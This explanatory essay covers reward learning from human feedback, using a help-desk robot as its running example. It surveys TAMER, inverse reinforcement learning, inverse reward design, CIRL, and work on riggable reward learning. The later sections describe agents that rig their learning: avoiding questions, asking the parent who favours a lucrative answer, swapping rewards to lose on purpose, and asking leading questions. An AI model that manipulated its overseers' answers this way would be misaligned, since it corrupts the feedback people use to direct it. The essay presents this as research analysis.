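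In the first experiment, 92% of people said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing, so most expected dogs to take the future into account. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct. But teachers differed in what they praised. Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A designer who builds in one interpretation of praise will therefore misread some teachers.

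In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback from people works best when the learner treats it as information about an action's value. In their example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that only maximised praise would have no reason to continue.

TAMER avoids the loop by ignoring future rewards. Once the robot has seen the card, resetting the password earns a reward of 1 and clearing the form earns −0.5, so it resets the password. In this example, any discount factor below about 0.82 has the same effect. Knox and Stone (*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2014) tested the problem in a grid where the goal was 19 moves from the start. They found that 86.6% of trainers created a loop with positive total reward, and that agents performed much worse as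 the discount factor approached 1.

When the agent ignores the future, the trainer has to judge every step, and the agent cannot find a better method than the one she rewards. If she praises only quick resets, the robot won't discover that teaching students a recovery method saves them a second visit. Her habits then limit the robot much as a designer's formula would.

A farsighted agent could do better, so Knox and Stone also tried returning the agent to the start each time it reached the goal and letting it count the rewards it would earn from there. At the help desk, the robot would also count the praise from the next visitor. It would then earn an average of 1 per step by finishing each visit and 0.25 by looping, so it would finish. In the grid, agents trained this way did well at every discount factor below 1, but they could replan over all 30 positions about 40 times per move. Performance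 fell again when the researchers limited them to updating mainly nearby positions, as a more complex task might require.

### Inferring a reward from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from what people do. Given someone's behaviour, the algorithm looks for a reward that would explain it. Like the preference learning in the navigation study, it needs a model of how people choose, and a common one is

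P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one visit is worth 1 more than another, someone with β = 1 chooses the better visit 73% of the time, and someone with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time.

Different rewards can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. For example, a clerk who resets every password within a minute may want to save visitors time, or she may have a manager who counts resets. Both motives lead to the same behaviour on a busy morning, but they could lead her to act differently on a quiet evening when a student asks her to explain the recovery method. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this ambiguity isn't a fundamental problem if the robot only has to imitate the clerk. It becomes one when the robot has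 to act on her motives in a new situation. Observing her in several settings can narrow the possibilities, so a designer should record her at both busy and quiet times.

The model of how people choose is also wrong to some extent. People are often averse to risk, and their impatience doesn't follow a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm that learns the model and the reward together from the same behaviour, by looking for the simplest overall explanation, always allows useless solutions. A clerk who keeps people waiting could like making them wait and be good at it, or hate it and fail every time to avoid it. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so the designer has to supply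 some assumptions about people.

### Options the person did not have

One such assumption is about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

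The same mistake can reverse what a robot learns at the help desk. Suppose a clerk has to phone head office about certain accounts, and she can call a number with a 20-minute wait or one with a 30-minute wait. She calls the first. The robot considers two hypotheses, that ten minutes of waiting is worth −1 to her or that it is worth 1, and starts by giving them equal probability. With β = 1, its conclusion depends on which waits it thinks she could have chosen:

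| Assumed options (minutes) | Probability that she dislikes waiting |
|---|---|
| 20, 30 | 73% |
| 1, 5, 20 | 10% |
| 1, 5, 20, 30 | 25% |

The first row has the true options. In the second row, the longest available wait is 20 minutes, so the robot becomes 90% confident that she enjoys waiting. Adding the 30-minute option makes the robot less confident but still wrong.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's true options. When the robot wrongly assumed the person had a better option and also missed some options she did have, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 at worst. When it assumed extra options but missed none, regret averaged 0.23. The median was zero in both cases, so most mistakes did no harm. The researchers therefore suggest erring towards assuming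 too many options. But they drew most of the option sets at random, so the results don't measure how often real people's blind spots cause the harmful kind of mistake.

Asking people to compare two visits largely avoids the problem, because the robot has a record of which two it showed them. But the designer still chooses the visits, so people can't express a preference for a lesson on account recovery if none of the visits includes one.

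### Staying uncertain about the reward

A robot can also keep several possible rewards in mind instead of settling on one. Inverse reward design, the 2017 method that treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, uses Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The first factor on the right is large if following the written reward in the situations the designer had in mind would have produced high true reward.

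Suppose she writes a reward of one point per unlocked account and tests the robot with colleagues who are locked out of their own accounts. Two hypotheses about what she wants are:

- *Anyone:* unlocking an account is worth 1, whoever asks.
- *Owners only:* unlocking an account for its owner is worth 1, and unlocking it for someone else costs 10.

The written reward works equally well in the tests under both hypotheses, so a robot that started out considering them equally likely still does. Then a student asks it to unlock her roommate's account. Unlocking it has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and refusing has a value of 0. If consulting a clerk reduces the reward by 0.1 and the robot will follow the clerk's answer, consulting has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. The robot therefore asks the clerk, whereas one that took the written reward literally would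 have unlocked the account.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot learns what a person wants while it helps her. The two play a game in which they share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both gain when the person makes her wishes clear and the robot learns them.

For instance, the robot might not know whether a student is in a hurry or wants to learn the recovery method. A quick password reset is worth 1 to her if she is in a hurry and 0.4 if she isn't. A lesson is worth 0 if she is in a hurry and 1 if she isn't. With equal probabilities, the reset is worth 0.7 on average and the lesson 0.5. Asking subtracts 0.1 but leads to the right choice, which is worth 1 either way, so the robot asks and the result is worth 0.9. But suppose she first glances at the clock, which 90% of hurried students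 do and only 10% of the others. The probability that she is in a hurry rises to 0.9 and the reset becomes worth 0.94, so the robot resets her password without asking. A student who knows how the robot learns might glance at the clock on purpose.

Both methods depend on which hypotheses the designer includes. Uncertainty reduces the harm from a designer's mistake only if the correct hypothesis, or something close to it, is among them. If "owners only" is missing, the robot opens the roommate's account without checking first. If she includes hundreds of far-fetched hypotheses, the robot may consult the clerk about everything.

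### When the designer misunderstands the robot

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer knows roughly what a reward will make the robot do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study the case where she doesn't. In their framework, the designer has expectations about which states the robot should visit or avoid. She chooses a reward that would meet those expectations if the robot and its surroundings worked as she believes. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy for the real robot violates an expectation.

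Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that, in some cases, no reward can both seem right to the designer and work in reality. Their example is a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has them the wrong way round, so any reward that seems right to her makes the robot press the unsafe switch. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single reward that fits both the designer's intended environment and the real one.

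That conclusion is too broad, because the example works only if the reward is attached to the switches. In their framework, a reward depends on a state and an action, and the robot takes no further action after it reaches an end state, so the designer can reward only the presses. If she could reward reaching the safe state instead, the robot would use its correct knowledge to choose the switch. The same reward would then work both in the situation she imagines and in the real one. For a help desk, this is an argument for rewarding a working account instead of a click on a particular menu item.

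The example still shows how inference can fail. If the designer has already written "one point for the left switch", a robot that assumes she understands the switches will infer that she wants the unsafe state. As in the clerk's phone call, a wrong belief about the person reverses the inference. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot use the written reward to infer which states the designer expects it to visit or avoid, and then ask her about them. A test run would also help here, since she would see the robot enter the unsafe state.

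### Robots that ask targeted questions

Asking people questions helps only if the robot knows what to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright while her distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, the demonstrations depend on each feature's importance multiplied by the attention she gives it. If she gives the laptop no attention, the demonstrations contain no information about its importance.

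Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. It learns the reward using the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the others. In simulation, the method generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features did.

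Twelve people then guided a real robot arm in three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The score compares the trajectories the robot would choose before and after the new demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible quality:

| Before asking, the robot | Average change in score |
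|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| named the feature | +0.021 |

The gain was small and came from how the software weighted the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, the score in the third condition fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. They defend using it only in the third condition because the robot can identify what people were trying to show only in that condition. Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce people's workload. Five people preferred seeing the robot's behaviour and five preferred hearing the explanation.

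The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in practice. The robot always named the correct feature, and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the robot can distinguish indifference from inattention in real people.

In simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first selected the features a typical person would consider necessary. It filtered out the bowl, among other things, so the robot never asked about it. Most people are spared a pointless question, but someone allergic to the food in her bowl might want the robot to keep the cup well away from it. The prescription now comes from the language model's assumptions about a typical person. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, which would help if the filter let unusual features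 through.

### When the robot can influence the answer

A robot that learns its reward while working may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". If the child adopts whichever answer it hears and wants the highest reward, it asks the mother. It would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 whichever career was right, because 9 is more than 1.

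A learning process is called *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward it expects to learn. Preventing this isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns a point for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program makes the swap. The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change.

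In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent knew this, but it gave each career a probability of one half until it heard an answer. It therefore asked nobody and went for the banker's money, which it calculated had an expected reward of 4.9. By the correct reward, it earned −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A help-desk robot could have a similar reason not to ask whether a student wants a lesson, if lessons are harder to give than resets. It could also ask a leading question, such as "You just want a quick reset, don't you?"

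Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said without the agent's interference. They compare this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the person would have written. In the simulation, an agent with this kind of reward went straight to the stethoscope. A help desk could approximate this reward by having visitors write down what they want before they talk to the robot.

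Making the learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with the reason for learning from people. The designer has to define in advance whose answers count and what counts as asking, because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A student who realises during the visit that she asked for the wrong thing needs a way to correct the form, but the robot could then influence how she corrects it.

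It also assumes there is a fixed answer to discover. Inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning make a similar assumption by treating the person's goal as an unknown fact. But a student's wishes may change because of the robot. She may lose interest in learning to reset her password if, after a few visits, the robot has always done it for her in thirty seconds, or she may prefer to manage alone after one good lesson. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight ways of defining what an agent should aim for when preferences can change. All eight either risked encouraging undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious.

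A partial remedy is to have the robot consider only the current visit, so that it gains nothing from shaping what students will want next month. But then it also gains nothing from a lesson that benefits a student next month. A designer could have staff decide which lessons are worthwhile, then reward the robot for giving one when a student agrees to it. This brings back some prescription about what the robot may teach, but leaves the choice to the student.

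### When people disagree

Even if the robot influences nobody, its teachers may disagree. In another of the career simulations, each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the agent adopted the first answer it heard. It asked the father because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Its reward was only 2.45 when the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. At a help desk, the easiest people to learn from are those who enjoy talking to robots. A robot that learns mainly from them may become chattier than most visitors would like.

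Surveying everyone equally removes that bias but leaves the question of how to combine the answers. Suppose small talk makes a visit worth 0.1 more to 60% of visitors and 1 less to the other 40%. If everyone compares a chatty visit with a brief one and answers consistently, the chatty one wins 60% of the comparisons. The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a robot that adopts the winner lowers the average value of a visit by 0.34. Averaging can also produce behaviour that nobody wants, such as a robot that stands 0.9 metres away when half the visitors are most comfortable with it at 0.6 metres and half at 1.2.

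For manners like these, the robot can learn that different people want different things and adapt to each visitor. Asking "Would you like a chat, or just the reset?" takes little time and lets both groups have the visit they prefer. The robot should ask each visitor rather than infer her preference from her nationality or appearance, because she may not share the average preference of her group. She should also be able to change her answer, since someone who liked a joke last week may be in a hurry today.

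Adapting to each person doesn't resolve disagreements about something they share. If one student wants a ten-minute lesson while nine others wait behind her, a robot with complete data on what all ten want still needs a rule for weighing her lesson against their time. The university has to set that rule, and if it writes the rule down, students who think it unfair can at least object to it.
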